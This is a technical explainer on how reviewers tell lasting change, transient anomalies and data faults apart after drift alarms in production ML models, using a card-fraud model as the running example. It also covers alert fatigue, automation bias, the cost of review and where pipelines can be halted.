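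## How a reviewer tells lasting change from a passing anomaly or a data fault

A wrong country code can pass every automatic check, so a person may still have to find out why an alarm went off. In the running example, false alerts on foreign payments may have risen because of a new marketplace (a regime change), a ticket sale (a transient anomaly) or a broken country field (a data fault). A reviewer can look for the cause in this order:

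1. Check the data feed and recent software releases.
2. Find out which features and groups of payments changed.
3. Compare the records with an independent source.
4. Look for events outside the company.
5. Obtain labels for a sample of cases.
6. Decide on the cause and the response.

Two published procedures also start with internal faults. Evidently AI's *My data drifted. What's next?* (2021), a guide from a monitoring software vendor, calls data quality "almost always the first suspect". In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues first ask which part of the system a change came from, then which component, and only then whether an outside event could explain it. The early checks are usually the quickest, and an undetected fault would make the later ones misleading.

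### The feed and recent releases

The reviewer first checks whether every data job ran, when each feature was last updated and which software changed that week. For example, if the share of foreign payments jumped within an hour of a software release, a data fault becomes more likely.

Reviewers rely on the pipeline's records of its own operation to tell a data fault from a real change. In their 2026 work on counterfactual testing, Leest and colleagues describe a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If a join between two tables fails, the software fills in zero for some users' listening activity. The data then look as though people have lost interest, although they are listening as much as before. A flag that records whether each join succeeded lets a reviewer distinguish the two cases, which look the same in the activity counts. Leest and colleagues also suggest storing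 the age of each data snapshot, the delay in processing events and the version of the software that computed each feature.

Clean logs make a data fault less likely but don't rule it out, because they cover only the parts of the pipeline that someone chose to monitor. For example, a bank's logs wouldn't show that a payment processor had changed its definition of "foreign".

The speed of the change is another clue. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, studies industrial sensors, where physics limits how fast a quantity such as a water level can move. A faster jump must come from the sensor or the data path. Payments have no such strict limit, but a jump in foreign transactions across most cardholders within a minute still suggests a fault. Exact repeats of earlier data, runs of zeros and impossible values also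 suggest a fault in the data path.

### Which payments changed

Next, the reviewer breaks the change down by group. Suppose frequent travellers make 50% of their payments abroad and other cardholders make 10%. If travellers' share of all payments grows from 25% to 62.5%, the overall share of foreign payments rises from 20% to 35%, although neither group has changed its habits. This pattern makes a fault in the country field less likely, because the shift towards travellers explains the rise.

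If the foreign share rises within both groups, either people are behaving differently or the software is recording their payments differently. Splitting the data by software version and by merchant can help distinguish the two. If the jump appears only on terminals with the new software, a fault is much more likely, unless the release went only to a region where something else happened. If it appears at only one merchant, that points to the ticket sale or the marketplace.

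Breaking the data down by segment can also help a team limit the damage while the cause is unknown. Evidently AI gives the example of a marketing model whose location feature has drifted. About 40% of the data comes from new or previously rare regions, and the rest resembles the training set. The team can keep using the model for familiar regions and apply simple rules elsewhere.

To choose a response, a reviewer needs to know which part of the distribution moved and whether a data fault caused the change. *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining if P(Y|X) has changed, reweighting or recalibrating the model if only P(X) has changed, and collecting more data if the old and new inputs barely overlap. These categories don't include data faults, so a reviewer who followed this scheme could retrain the model on records with a broken country field.

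Detectors can also get the type of drift wrong. In the experiments in *What Changed?*, the error detector DDM at its default settings raised an alarm on 80% of runs with no drift, and it classed every input shift as a change in P(Y|X). A detector that compared only inputs missed every change in P(Y|X) on two standard artificial datasets. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), drifts with different causes leave distinct patterns in the data, but that evidence comes from a simulator where the causes were known.

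### A second record of the same event

Some causes are impossible to tell apart from one series of measurements. Klymenko proves this for a sensor whose reading is

y_t = x_t + b_t + n_t

where x is the true value, b the sensor's own error and n random noise. If the reading rises by a constant amount, the rise could be in x or in b, and the readings would have exactly the same distribution. No test on y alone can do better than chance unless it uses outside knowledge, such as the limit on speed.

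A second sensor greatly improved attribution in Klymenko's simulations. With one channel, the method attributed only 2 of 207 detected cases of slow sensor drift to the sensor. With a second channel that measured how fast the true value was changing, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. Across all types of event, correct attributions rose from 91.2% to 99.0%. This setup favoured the method because the simulated faults never affected the second channel. When Klymenko added faults to real industrial recordings and used only one channel, the method attributed 84.5% of detected events correctly.

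For payments, the second record could be the shop's registered address or the card network's own country code. It has to be independent of the field being checked, because a dashboard that reads the same broken field will show the same error.

A few lookups may be enough. Suppose the share of payments marked as foreign has risen from 20% to 35%, and wrongly marked domestic shops account for the entire rise. Then 15 of every 35 payments marked as foreign, or 43%, are really domestic. If a reviewer looks up the shops behind ten randomly chosen payments marked as foreign, the chance that none is domestic is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. If all ten shops are foreign, this kind of fault is very unlikely, but the ticket sale and the marketplace are still possible.

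### Events outside the company

If the records are right, the reviewer needs to know what happened in the world and how long it will last. An event with an end date, such as a concert sale, makes a transient anomaly more likely. A new marketplace or a change in the law makes a regime change more likely. The model's features may not show either kind of event, so the reviewer may have to ask colleagues in marketing or fraud investigation.

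*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of an online shop where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. The shop may have run a campaign that attracted older customers, a competitor may have held a flash sale, or a database change may have corrupted the data. The review suggests checking how fresh the features are, the error logs, the campaign calendar and market news. It recommends retraining if the competitor's sale is the cause, which is questionable if the sale ends before the new model is ready.

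A reviewer can easily find an event that seems to explain an alarm. If something notable happens on one day in three, finding an event on the day of the alarm is at most three times as likely if an event caused the alarm as if none did. The explanation is stronger if it correctly predicts a detail that the reviewer hasn't checked yet, such as a rise limited to ticket sellers.

Sometimes neither a known fault nor a known outside factor explains a change, and for these cases Leest and colleagues include "cannot determine" as a possible result of their causal system maps.

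### Putting the clues together

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine what a reviewer believed before with a new clue:

P(cause | clue) = P(cause) · P(clue | cause) / P(clue)

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured rates. The clue is that the alarm began within an hour of a software release. The likelihood in each row is the chance of seeing this clue if that row's cause is the true one.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
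|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.92 |
| Transient anomaly | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Regime change | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.325. The release timing makes a fault by far the most likely explanation. A transient anomaly is still one and a half times as likely as a regime change, because that timing was equally unlikely under both.

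Now suppose the card network's records agree that the shops are foreign. If the chance of this is 5% under a fault and 90% under each of the other causes, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. This one check removes most of the confidence that the release timing created. The calculation treats the two clues as independent. A reviewer who counted the same evidence twice, for instance from two dashboards that use the same field, would be far too confident.

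Time helps to distinguish a lasting change from a passing anomaly. Suppose the reviewer has ruled out a data fault, leaving odds of three to two in favour of a passing anomaly. If only one passing anomaly in ten lasts longer than a week, and the drift has lasted that long, the probability of a lasting change is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.03), or 87%. But waiting a week is costly if the cause is a new type of fraud.

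### Writing down scenarios in advance

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) proposed Expert Monitoring, a way to prepare this reasoning before an alarm, because the engineer on call often hasn't built the model and may know little about the business behind it.

One example is a web shop that predicts which customers will leave from their age and recent page visits. The shop runs a campaign aimed at young people, so its average customer gets younger. The link between the features and leaving stays the same, so the model is still valid. A competitor then runs its own campaign for young people, and the shop's young customers visit less and start to switch. The relation the model learned no longer holds. A detector that monitors inputs would raise an alarm in both cases, but the alarm wouldn't show which one needed a response.

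In Expert Monitoring, engineers study past drops in performance and interview colleagues from marketing, product development and other teams about events that could affect the model. They record each event as a scenario, with its likely duration and severity, whether it may recur and, optionally, how to respond. Experts also describe how the event would change the features. For instance, an expert confident that a campaign would bring the average age to 18 could enter a normal distribution with mean 18 and standard deviation 1.

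When drift appears, the software calculates how well each scenario M predicts the new data D, averaged over the expert's uncertainty about the parameters θ:

P(D|M) = ∫ P(D|θ,M) · P(θ|M) dθ

The system computes a Bayes factor for each scenario by dividing the probability of the observed data under that scenario by their probability under a reference model based on the training data. Engineers see the scenarios with their Bayes factors. The system can also trigger the response for the top scenario automatically once its Bayes factor passes a threshold.

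Here is a simplified illustration for a day when 35% of payments are foreign. Each scenario forecasts the share as a normal distribution.

| Scenario | Forecast (mean ± standard deviation) | Density at 35% | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions (reference) | 20% ± 5 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| Summer travel | 30% ± 5 | 0.0484 | 55 |
| Broken country field | 60% ± 20 | 0.0091 | 10 |

The travel scenario ranks first, but both scenarios would pass the threshold of 5 that Leest and colleagues used in their test of Expert Monitoring. The ranking also includes only events that someone wrote down, so if a new marketplace had caused the rise and nobody had thought of it, travel would still rank first.

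A vague forecast can be better than a precise one that is wrong. If the expert had forecast 25% ± 2 for summer travel, the scenario's Bayes factor would be about 0.0008, so the correct scenario would fit far worse than normal conditions. With a forecast of 25% ± 8, the Bayes factor would be 26. Leest and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Accurate and confident estimates usually gave the best results, but the software could also identify a scenario from a poor estimate if the expert had stated enough uncertainty.

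That test used only simulated scenarios, not real alarms, and didn't show whether engineers made better decisions. Leest and colleagues planned workshops, interviews and surveys to find out whether experts could describe events in enough detail and whether engineers would find the method helpful. No results from these seem to have appeared, and the group's later work on system maps and counterfactual tests takes a different approach.

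### Auditing a sample of labels

The clues so far don't show directly whether the model's predictions have got worse. A label audit obtains the true outcomes for a random sample of recent cases. To distinguish an error rate p₁ from a normal rate p₀, the sample size is approximately

n = ( (z_α·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282. If the normal error rate is 5% and the team wants to detect a rise to 10%, n is about 220. The reviewer would conclude that the error rate had risen if about 17 or more of the 220 predictions were wrong. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 4,400 labels.

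The cases have to be chosen at random, not because they look suspicious. In card fraud, however, 220 random payments would contain 0.44 frauds on average, so auditing them would show almost nothing about how many frauds the model misses. Auditing a random sample of alerts is more practical. By the same formula, about 93 alerts are enough to detect the running example's rise in false alerts from 40% to 55%. Investigators who check 100 cards a day could review them in roughly a day.

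If the audit finds no increase in errors, retraining is less urgent whatever the cause. If it does find an increase, the cause could still be a lasting change, a passing anomaly or a data fault, so the reviewer can correct the suspect field in the audited cases and run the model again. If the errors return to normal, a data fault is the likely cause. If they stay high after the correction, a real change is more likely, though the audit can't show how long it will last.

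Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) build such audits into an automatic system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*. The system estimates the probabilities of several types of drift and uses randomly sampled labels to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is too high, the system stops making unverified predictions and hands cases to a fallback, such as a person, before it rolls back or retrains the model. On a stream of hospital images, the system had no safety violations, compared with seven for a version without the bound.

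Each label has an assigned cost of 0.05 units and each retraining a cost of 12, so 220 labels would cost 11, almost as much as retraining. A team's real costs could be very different. The system's possible diagnoses are no drift, covariate drift, concept drift and drift in a subgroup. A data fault isn't among them, so a reviewer would still have to check for one.

Labels may come too late for an audit to help. Investigators can phone cardholders within days, but many chargebacks take more than a month to arrive, by which time a ticket sale would be over. In a churn dataset that Leest and colleagues used for their counterfactual tests, the model scores each subscription a week before it expires, and the label depends on whether the customer renews within 30 days after expiry. A full set of outcomes therefore takes 37 days. For loans, an audit of recent decisions could take years.

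A team can estimate current performance from older labels, but it has to know what caused the drift first. Leest and colleagues tested two methods on the churn model's F1-score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when users had really become less active, but by 0.16 when a failed join had only made them look inactive. Optimal transport matches current cases to old ones and carries over their labels. Its estimate was off by 0.41 when the drop in activity was real and by 0.05 when the join had failed. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance hadn't changed was more accurate than either method.

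### Tools that explain a change

Plots are the simplest aid for a reviewer. Evidently AI's open-source library plots each feature's old and new distributions, and its guide also recommends comparing correlations between features. A manufacturing engineer might recognise that a correlation makes no physical sense and could come only from a particular equipment failure.

Other tools divide a change among its possible sources. Many use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages each source's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Suppose the foreign share rose from 20% to 35% while both the mix of customers and the rule for marking payments changed. With only the new mix, the share would be 26%, and with only the new rule, 30%. The mix adds 6 points if it changes first and 5 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 5.5. The rule adds 10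 points if it changes first and 9 if it changes second, so its value is 9.5. The two values add up to the full 15-point rise.

This result is a reason for the reviewer to check the rule first, but it doesn't show whether the new rule is a mistake or whether the new mix will last. The calculation also requires the team to know what the data would have looked like with only one change, which is the hard part in practice. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) applies a similar method to a real ad-matching system and reports that the method outperformed recent alternatives on simulated data.

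Leest and colleagues propose using Shapley values with their causal system maps, which link outside factors, data pipelines, models and business decisions. They recommend parallel investigations when several parts of the map share responsibility for a change. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, says that such diagnosis can distinguish internal faults from external changes and reduce unnecessary retraining. These benefits are still unproven, because the original proposal contains no experiments. The method would also need detailed tracking of individual records through every system, which Leest and colleagues describe as an open problem.

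### Language models as assistants

A language model could read drift reports and summarise them for the reviewer, but there is little measured evidence on how well this works. In *Feature Engineering for Agents*, Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant called CAMA. It organises the monitoring results, uses a language model to analyse each feature separately, and combines the analyses into a report.

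GPT-4o generated the test's three artificial datasets, on loan default, eligibility and chronic illness. It also wrote 39 multiple-choice questions per dataset and tried to answer them from each report. With the largest Llama model in the test, GPT-4o answered 92.3% of the questions correctly from CAMA's reports, compared with 59.0% for the next best methods.

Most of this gap came from missing information. GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting, one of the two runners-up, replied that it didn't know the answer to 35.9% of the questions, so it gave wrong answers to only 5.1%, compared with 7.7% for CAMA. CAMA's reports were more complete, but there is no sign they were more reliable on the points they covered. They also used more than four times as many tokens.

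The study didn't test whether CAMA could tell a data fault from a real change, or whether people made better decisions with its reports. Newer language models would probably write better reports, but a fluent explanation of the wrong cause could still mislead a reviewer. An assistant given only the drift statistics has the same problem as any other method with a single source of data. To do the steps above, it would also need release logs, independent records and a calendar of events.

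### From a verdict to an action

The reviewer doesn't need to be certain that the data is bad before holding back a retraining run. Under the earlier rule for blocking a model, even a 10% chance can be enough. In the Bayesian example, the probability of a fault was still 40% after the card network's records had lowered it, so the team should wait for another check before training on those payments.

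In their work on Expert Monitoring, Leest and colleagues suggest matching the response to the expected course of the drift: a full retraining after an abrupt change, an earlier model when a past situation returns, and a simpler temporary model during a brief disturbance. Evidently AI also suggests expert judgement and hand-written rules as fallbacks when there are too few labels to retrain. Any decision to wait should have a deadline, since a disturbance that lasts longer than expected is probably not transient.

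| Verdict | Action | In the fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault with a known source | Repair the feed and quarantine the affected records | Correct the country field, then recalculate any stored features that used it |
| Suspected data fault | Quarantine the suspect records and keep looking for the source | Keep payments from the updated terminals out of training |
| Transient anomaly, tolerable errors | Wait, with a date for the next check | Keep the incumbent until the ticket sale ends |
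| Transient anomaly, costly errors | Use a temporary fallback for the affected cases | Apply hand-written rules to payments at the ticket seller |
| Return of an earlier situation | Reuse an old model after testing it on recent data | Bring back last year's holiday model |
| Regime change with enough new labels | Retrain on data from after the change | Train a challenger on payments that include the new marketplace |
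| Regime change with too few new labels | Use a fallback and collect labels, then retrain | Have investigators check a random sample of marketplace payments |
| Real change in the inputs, no increase in errors | Keep the model and consider adjusting the alarm | Compare August with earlier Augusts |
| Cause unknown | Hold retraining, limit the model's use where errors are costly, and set a deadline | Send high-value foreign payments to investigators while the search continues |

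## How well reviewers cope: false alarms, missing expertise and delay

A reviewer can follow those steps only if they notice the alarm, know enough about the business to interpret it, and have time to investigate. Interviews with engineers suggest that many alarms go uninvestigated.

### Why engineers ignore most alerts

The most detailed account is *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), by Shankar, Garcia and colleagues. The team interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in production, each for 45 to 75 minutes. The engineers worked at companies of all sizes, on products such as self-driving cars, advertising, banking and chatbots. A later paper, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), reports the same interviews with some extra findings, so the two papers count as one study. Shankar also led the work on GATE.

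Six of the engineers described on-call rotations, in which one engineer is responsible for a model for a week or two, opens a ticket for each bug or complaint, and reports on the main incidents at the end of the shift. Ten engineers mentioned a shared queue of bugs, which was often too long for the team to clear promptly. Even a few extra alarms can create a backlog. If an engineer can investigate three alarms a day and four arrive, ten will be waiting after ten working days, and a new one will wait more than three days.

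Nine engineers described alerts on every feature and every prediction, a setup that makes frequent false alarms almost certain, as calculated earlier. One engineer, who worked on recommender systems, said "You typically ignore most alerts", estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could remember only one critical alert in years. With that record, ignoring most alerts is reasonable, because most investigations would find nothing urgent.

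Shankar and colleagues found that too many false alarms led to fatigue and then to silenced alerts, which could hide a real drop in performance. An engineer at a small language-technology company said that people were "getting bombed with these alerts". According to the 2024 paper, experienced engineers preferred to read and filter the alerts themselves. They can learn something about the system even from a false alarm if they know its usual pattern.

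The interviews also give reason to doubt that every drift alarm needs a reviewer. Seven engineers said that frequent retraining already handled slow, natural drift. Another engineer, whose team retrained its model every day, had never had a problem with a stale model. If a training job went wrong, the team switched back to another model. Missing and corrupted data caused more trouble because they made performance drop sharply. A reviewer is therefore likely to be more useful for spotting data faults than for approving routine updates.

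### What the larger studies add

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer, and about half had at most three years' experience with machine learning. Some respondents also reported alert fatigue, as part of a broader complaint about the extra work of monitoring. This complaint made up 40% of the answers about challenges, but only about 31 people (34%) answered that question. The survey confirms that alert fatigue exists outside the group of 18 engineers, but not how common it is.

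Late labels were a more prominent problem in the interviews than in the survey. Delayed labels were the data problem that engineers mentioned most often in interviews, and one engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for them. In the survey, the category that included missing labels made up only 8% of the answers about challenges. The participants' work may explain the difference, since education was the most common field in the survey and generative AI the most common technique. A fraud team's situation is closer to that of the engineer in finance.

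Survey participants also reported how long it takes to identify and fix a problem. 16% said less than a day, 44% said one or two days, and about 40% said three days or more. These times include the repair, so a reviewer's verdict should come sooner.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources. Of these, 37 were academic and the rest were mostly vendors' pages and other informal publications. The most common challenge, reported in 31 sources, was finding which component had caused a problem. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came up in 30 sources, and poor alerts or thresholds in 15. By this count, understanding an alarm is a more common problem than receiving too many.

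The count measures how often sources mention a problem, not how many teams have it. About two-thirds of the mentions come from papers that propose a method or pages that promote a tool. The review isn't independent confirmation either, since it cites the interviews and the survey and shares the survey's lead author. The survey participants also seemed less interested in diagnosis. When they chose improvements from a list of eight, explanations of problems and their causes received the fewest votes, at 7%.

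### The person on call may not know the business

The engineer on call may neither have built the model nor know the business behind it. A manager in advertising told Shankar and colleagues that on-call work was hard because engineers had alert fatigue and also needed expertise to know which alerts to act on. New engineers panicked in their first rotations because they didn't know where to look, so the company had them shadow a colleague beforehand.

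*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports a similar problem from seven group sessions with practitioners. In five, participants found it easy to detect a shift but hard to tell a technical failure from a harmless change. Some teams asked analysts who followed the business closely to explain what had happened. One participant described a typical transient anomaly, in which the model adapts to a passing event in the training data, but the pattern has disappeared by the time the model makes predictions.

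Asking an expert takes time. If an alarm goes off at 6 p.m. on Friday and only the marketing team can explain it, the reviewer may have to wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

Five of the 18 engineers said or implied that hand-written data checks were hard to sustain when people left. For example, if an engineer sets an alert for days when more than 45% of payments are foreign and then changes jobs, a successor can't tell whether 45% came from past data, a business rule or a guess. Some teams tried ready-made monitoring services instead, but two engineers complained that the resulting statistics were hard to interpret or act on. Poorly explained alerts can also add to alert fatigue, according to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. An engineer who never learns what caused an alert has no good basis for deciding whether to ignore the next one.

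### Unreliable alarms and automation bias

Hospitals have long had unreliable alarms. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on remote patient monitoring, notes that often more than 70% of alerts need no action. It cites earlier clinical studies that link large numbers of alarms to more overrides, slower responses and less trust in the monitoring system.

Drift reviewers probably react in the same direction as nurses, but we can't tell from the hospital figures how strongly. A nurse can usually find out within minutes whether an alarm was false by checking the patient, while a fraud reviewer may have to wait weeks for chargebacks. Drift reviewers may therefore go on ignoring a useful alarm, or trusting a useless one, for much longer than nurses would.

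Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In drift review, a reviewer could approve a challenger because a dashboard recommends retraining, or dismiss an alarm because a tool has rated it harmless.

A reviewer who often defers to a diagnostic tool could cancel out its benefit. Suppose the tool detects 60% of bad retraining runs and a reviewer working alone would catch 70%. If their errors are independent and the team blocks a run if either flags it, the team stops 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% of bad runs, though it also blocks more good ones. But if the reviewer accepts the tool's answer four times out of five, the team stops only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.88, or about 66%, which is less than the 70% the reviewer would catch without the tool.

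Much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation and medicine, and the size of the bias in drift review is unknown. No published study seems to have measured how accurately people judge drift alarms. Naveed and colleagues' review found only two user studies of monitoring methods, one on a language for specifying monitors and the other on tools for observing AI agents. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it and only nine tested it in live production. Sadeghian and colleagues planned to test their system without its alert response but stopped the test before launch, so the separate contribution of those alerts is unknown.

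A team could measure how well its own reviewers do by replaying old incidents and adding artificial faults to copies of real data, without telling the reviewers which cases are artificial. If they catch 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Even a test this small would distinguish useful review from a formality, though planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

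### When review is worth the delay

Let p be the chance that retraining is the right response to an alarm. (In the earlier rule for blocking a model, p was the chance that the data were bad.) Compared with automatic retraining, review pays if

(1 − p)·s·H > p·(h·D + m·M) + c

The left side is the expected saving, where s is the share of bad retraining runs that the reviewer catches and H is the harm one bad run would do. The right side is the expected cost. Review delays a good run by h hours, at a loss of D per hour. The reviewer also wrongly blocks a share m of good runs, at a loss of M each. The review itself costs c.

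For example, a fraud team might estimate that s = 70%, H = €50,000, h = 6, D = €500, m = 10%, M = €40,000 and c = €1,000. The table compares two alarms. One began within an hour of a software release, so the team suspects a data fault. The other came after investigators had phoned cardholders and confirmed a new type of fraud.

| | Alarm after a software release | Alarm after confirmed new fraud |
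|---|---|---|
| Chance that retraining is right (p) | 40% | 90% |
| Expected saving from review | €21,000 | €3,500 |
| Expected cost of review | €3,800 | €7,300 |
| Net result | €17,200 gain | €3,800 loss |

Review is clearly worthwhile after the software release but not after the confirmed fraud. The hourly loss D would probably be higher during a new type of fraud, making review an even worse choice.

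The rule can also give the highest value of p at which review still pays:

p < (s·H − c) / (s·H + h·D + m·M)

With the team's figures, the limit is 81% if review takes six hours, 54% if it takes two days and 45% if it takes three, so a slow reviewer should handle only alarms that look quite suspicious.

Review is worthwhile only if it also does better than the simpler policy of blocking every retraining run that follows a suspicious alarm. After the software release, a blanket block would gain (1 − p)·H − p·M = €14,000 compared with automatic retraining, and a six-hour review would gain €3,200 more than the block. Each extra hour of review costs an average of €200. If review takes longer than 22 hours, a blanket block is better, and if it takes longer than 92 hours, even automatic retraining is better than review. If the alarm went off on Friday evening and the reviewer answered 63 hours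 later, review would still be better than automatic retraining but much worse than a block.

Fatigue can have a similar effect. If a tired reviewer catches only 20% of bad runs, the gain from a six-hour review falls from €17,200 to €2,200. A team that hasn't measured s could easily believe that its reviewers are protecting the model when a blanket block would do far better.

The rule assumes that waiting does no harm whenever retraining would be wrong. This isn't quite true during a long data fault, when the challenger can do better than the incumbent, as in the earlier example of failed lookups. The estimates of H and M are also likely to be rough, so the policy shouldn't rest on a narrow result in either direction.

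### Grouping and ranking the alarms

Combining related alarms is probably the easiest way to reduce the number that people have to read. If a broken location feed affects 12 features, the engineer on call needs only one ticket. GATE's feature groups serve this purpose. However, a second, unrelated fault could go unnoticed if its alarms join the same ticket.

*AlertGuardian* (2026) reports that software cut alerts by 95%, from 300,000 to about 15,000 a day, in a cloud-computing system with more than 10,000 alert rules. The software then checks the remaining alerts once a minute and decides whether an engineer needs to act, with a reported accuracy of 98%. At that accuracy, it would still make about 29 wrong decisions in its 1,440 daily checks. These are the developers' own figures, and the alerts concern cloud systems, not drift.

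Security teams have a similar problem with alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications on filtering, ranking and connecting these alerts. They found persistent gaps in testing under real working conditions, so good laboratory results may not mean that analysts make better decisions.

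Ranking alarms by expected harm helps when there are more than the team can investigate. Suppose one alarm has a 10% chance of being a fault that would cost €40,000, and another has a 60% chance of being a fault that would cost €2,000. Their expected harms are €4,000 and €1,200, so the first ranks higher. But if the first takes eight hours to investigate and the second takes one, the team prevents more harm per hour by starting with the second, provided the first can wait an hour.

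Estimating the harm before the labels arrive is the difficult part. The counterfactual tests by Leest and colleagues could help, but their estimates depend on knowing the cause of the drift, so a ranking shouldn't hide low-scoring alarms completely.

### Written playbooks

A playbook is a written guide to investigating and responding to an alarm. It could help an engineer who is new to a model, and would preserve some of the knowledge that is otherwise lost when experienced staff leave. For the alert on foreign payments, it could give the reason for the 45% limit, the owner of the country field, the causes of past alarms and a contact in marketing.

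The interviews suggest organising playbooks by symptom rather than cause. Shankar and colleagues found that most bugs seemed unique to one system, so a list of known causes would miss many new ones. Symptoms were more predictable. For example, a model that did well in testing but badly right after release often had a data problem. The engineers also nearly always investigated in the same way, by comparing groups of customers or data points until they found the one that was going wrong.

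In their review, Naveed and colleagues recommend a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause and its severity to a response. The engineer would approve each response at first, and software would carry it out alone only after the team had shown that it worked. They give no test results for this proposal. The catalogue could also worsen automation bias if engineers follow its first suggestion without checking that it fits.

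### Learning from past verdicts

A team can also use past verdicts to decide which alarms to show. The advertising manager's company had built a model to filter alerts, using data on how often engineers had acted on each type. This could remove a lot of noise, but engineers may also ignore valid alerts because they are busy, so the model may partly learn when the team was short of time.

Tuning on mistaken verdicts can hide real drift. Suppose 30 of 100 past alarms were genuine, but reviewers recognised only 18 of them. They dismissed the other 12, mostly cases of slow drift, along with all 70 false alarms. The team now considers a higher threshold:

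| Alarms | Before | Removed by the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, and reviewers confirmed them | 18 | 2 |
| Genuine, but reviewers dismissed them | 12 | 10 |
| False, and reviewers dismissed them | 70 | 35 |

The change removes 12 of the 30 genuine alarms, or 40%. Judged by the reviewers' verdicts, however, it appears to remove only 2 of the 18 confirmed alarms, or 11%, along with 45 of the 82 dismissed ones. The mistake is hard to discover because nobody reviews an alarm that never appears. Similarly, a lender that stops lending to a safe group never sees that the group would have repaid.

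Reviewing a random sample of the suppressed alarms would help only if the new verdicts were more accurate than the first. A sample of one fifth of the 47 suppressed alarms would contain about nine, including two or three genuine ones, but the same reviewers would probably dismiss most of the genuine ones again. In their review, Naveed and colleagues recommend sampling cases that raised no alert and checking any new settings against outcomes or expert judgement. For a fraud model, this would mean waiting for labels on the sampled cases, then measuring whether the model's errors had increased. They also advise testing new thresholds on a later period, since past data may not resemble the future.

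*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a working feedback loop of this kind for detecting drift in an AI agent's behaviour. Users mark each alert as true or false, and the software uses their answers to propose new settings. Before adopting them, it runs the same evaluation on the old and new settings to prevent an unnoticed loss of performance. This protects against users' wrong answers only if the evaluation includes the kind of drift they tend to miss. The thresholds came from just 100 artificial prompts, half normal and half showing drift.

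To save users' time, the software asks first about alerts close to the threshold. The developers estimate from theory that this reduces labelling work by a factor of ten, but they haven't tested the estimate with users. People may also judge these borderline alerts least reliably. At one bank in the interviews, junior analysts often disagreed about how to label data, and the bank didn't know how to resolve the conflicts. If two people independently judged some of the same alarms, the team could at least see how often they disagreed before letting their verdicts change a threshold.

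## Where the pipeline can be stopped and who may release it

A reviewer's decision can protect the model only if the pipeline waits for it. An interlock stops the pipeline from moving to its next step until a stated condition is met, such as a passed test or a person's approval. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a general scheme in which a drift signal can lead to investigation, retraining or rollback, so a single interlock before training covers only some of what can follow. A team can also place interlocks before data enter the training set, before a finished challenger scores live payments, and before a canary becomes a full release.

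Later stops come with better evidence, but by then an error may already have reached a model or a customer.

### Before data enter the training set

At this stage the team has the records, the results of the automatic checks and the logs of the data jobs, but usually no labels. It can keep out impossible values, stale feeds and payments from terminals with a suspect software update, but it can't tell when a valid country code is the wrong one.

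Waiting does little harm when labels arrive late, because most of the payments can't enter the training data for weeks. The decision is also easy to reverse, as long as the team keeps the quarantined records.

A long quarantine can still distort the training data. If the updated terminals handle 30% of payments and most of them are in one region, the next model will be trained on few payments from that region and almost none of its latest fraud. A narrower option is to blank only the country field on those payments and admit them for training. But the model may then learn to associate a missing country with that region, as it could with an error code.

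### Before training starts

Sadeghian and colleagues let their system retrain only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. To measure the fall, they leave out the last 200 records before the estimated start of the drift, since detectors react late and those records may already have drifted. If the detector has signalled drift but another condition isn't met, the system sends an alert and keeps the current model.

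These conditions prevent many false alarms and harmless shifts from triggering retraining. The broken country field could still meet all of them, because the recorded data have changed, the labels arrive as usual and the model is doing worse. Sadeghian and colleagues note that their third condition measures how much performance the current model has lost, not how much a new model would gain. They rely on other parts of the system to catch corrupt data.

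*A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025) adds an economic test that weighs the performance improvement against the computing cost before retraining begins. This can save money on pointless runs, but a challenger model can also seem worth its cost because it fits faulty data well.

A person may not need to stop the pipeline before retraining, since a trained model does no harm until somebody uses it. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of practitioners' advice, recommends separating the training pipeline from the deployment pipeline, for instance with a registry that stores trained models. The team can then train a challenger while the reviewer investigates the alarm.

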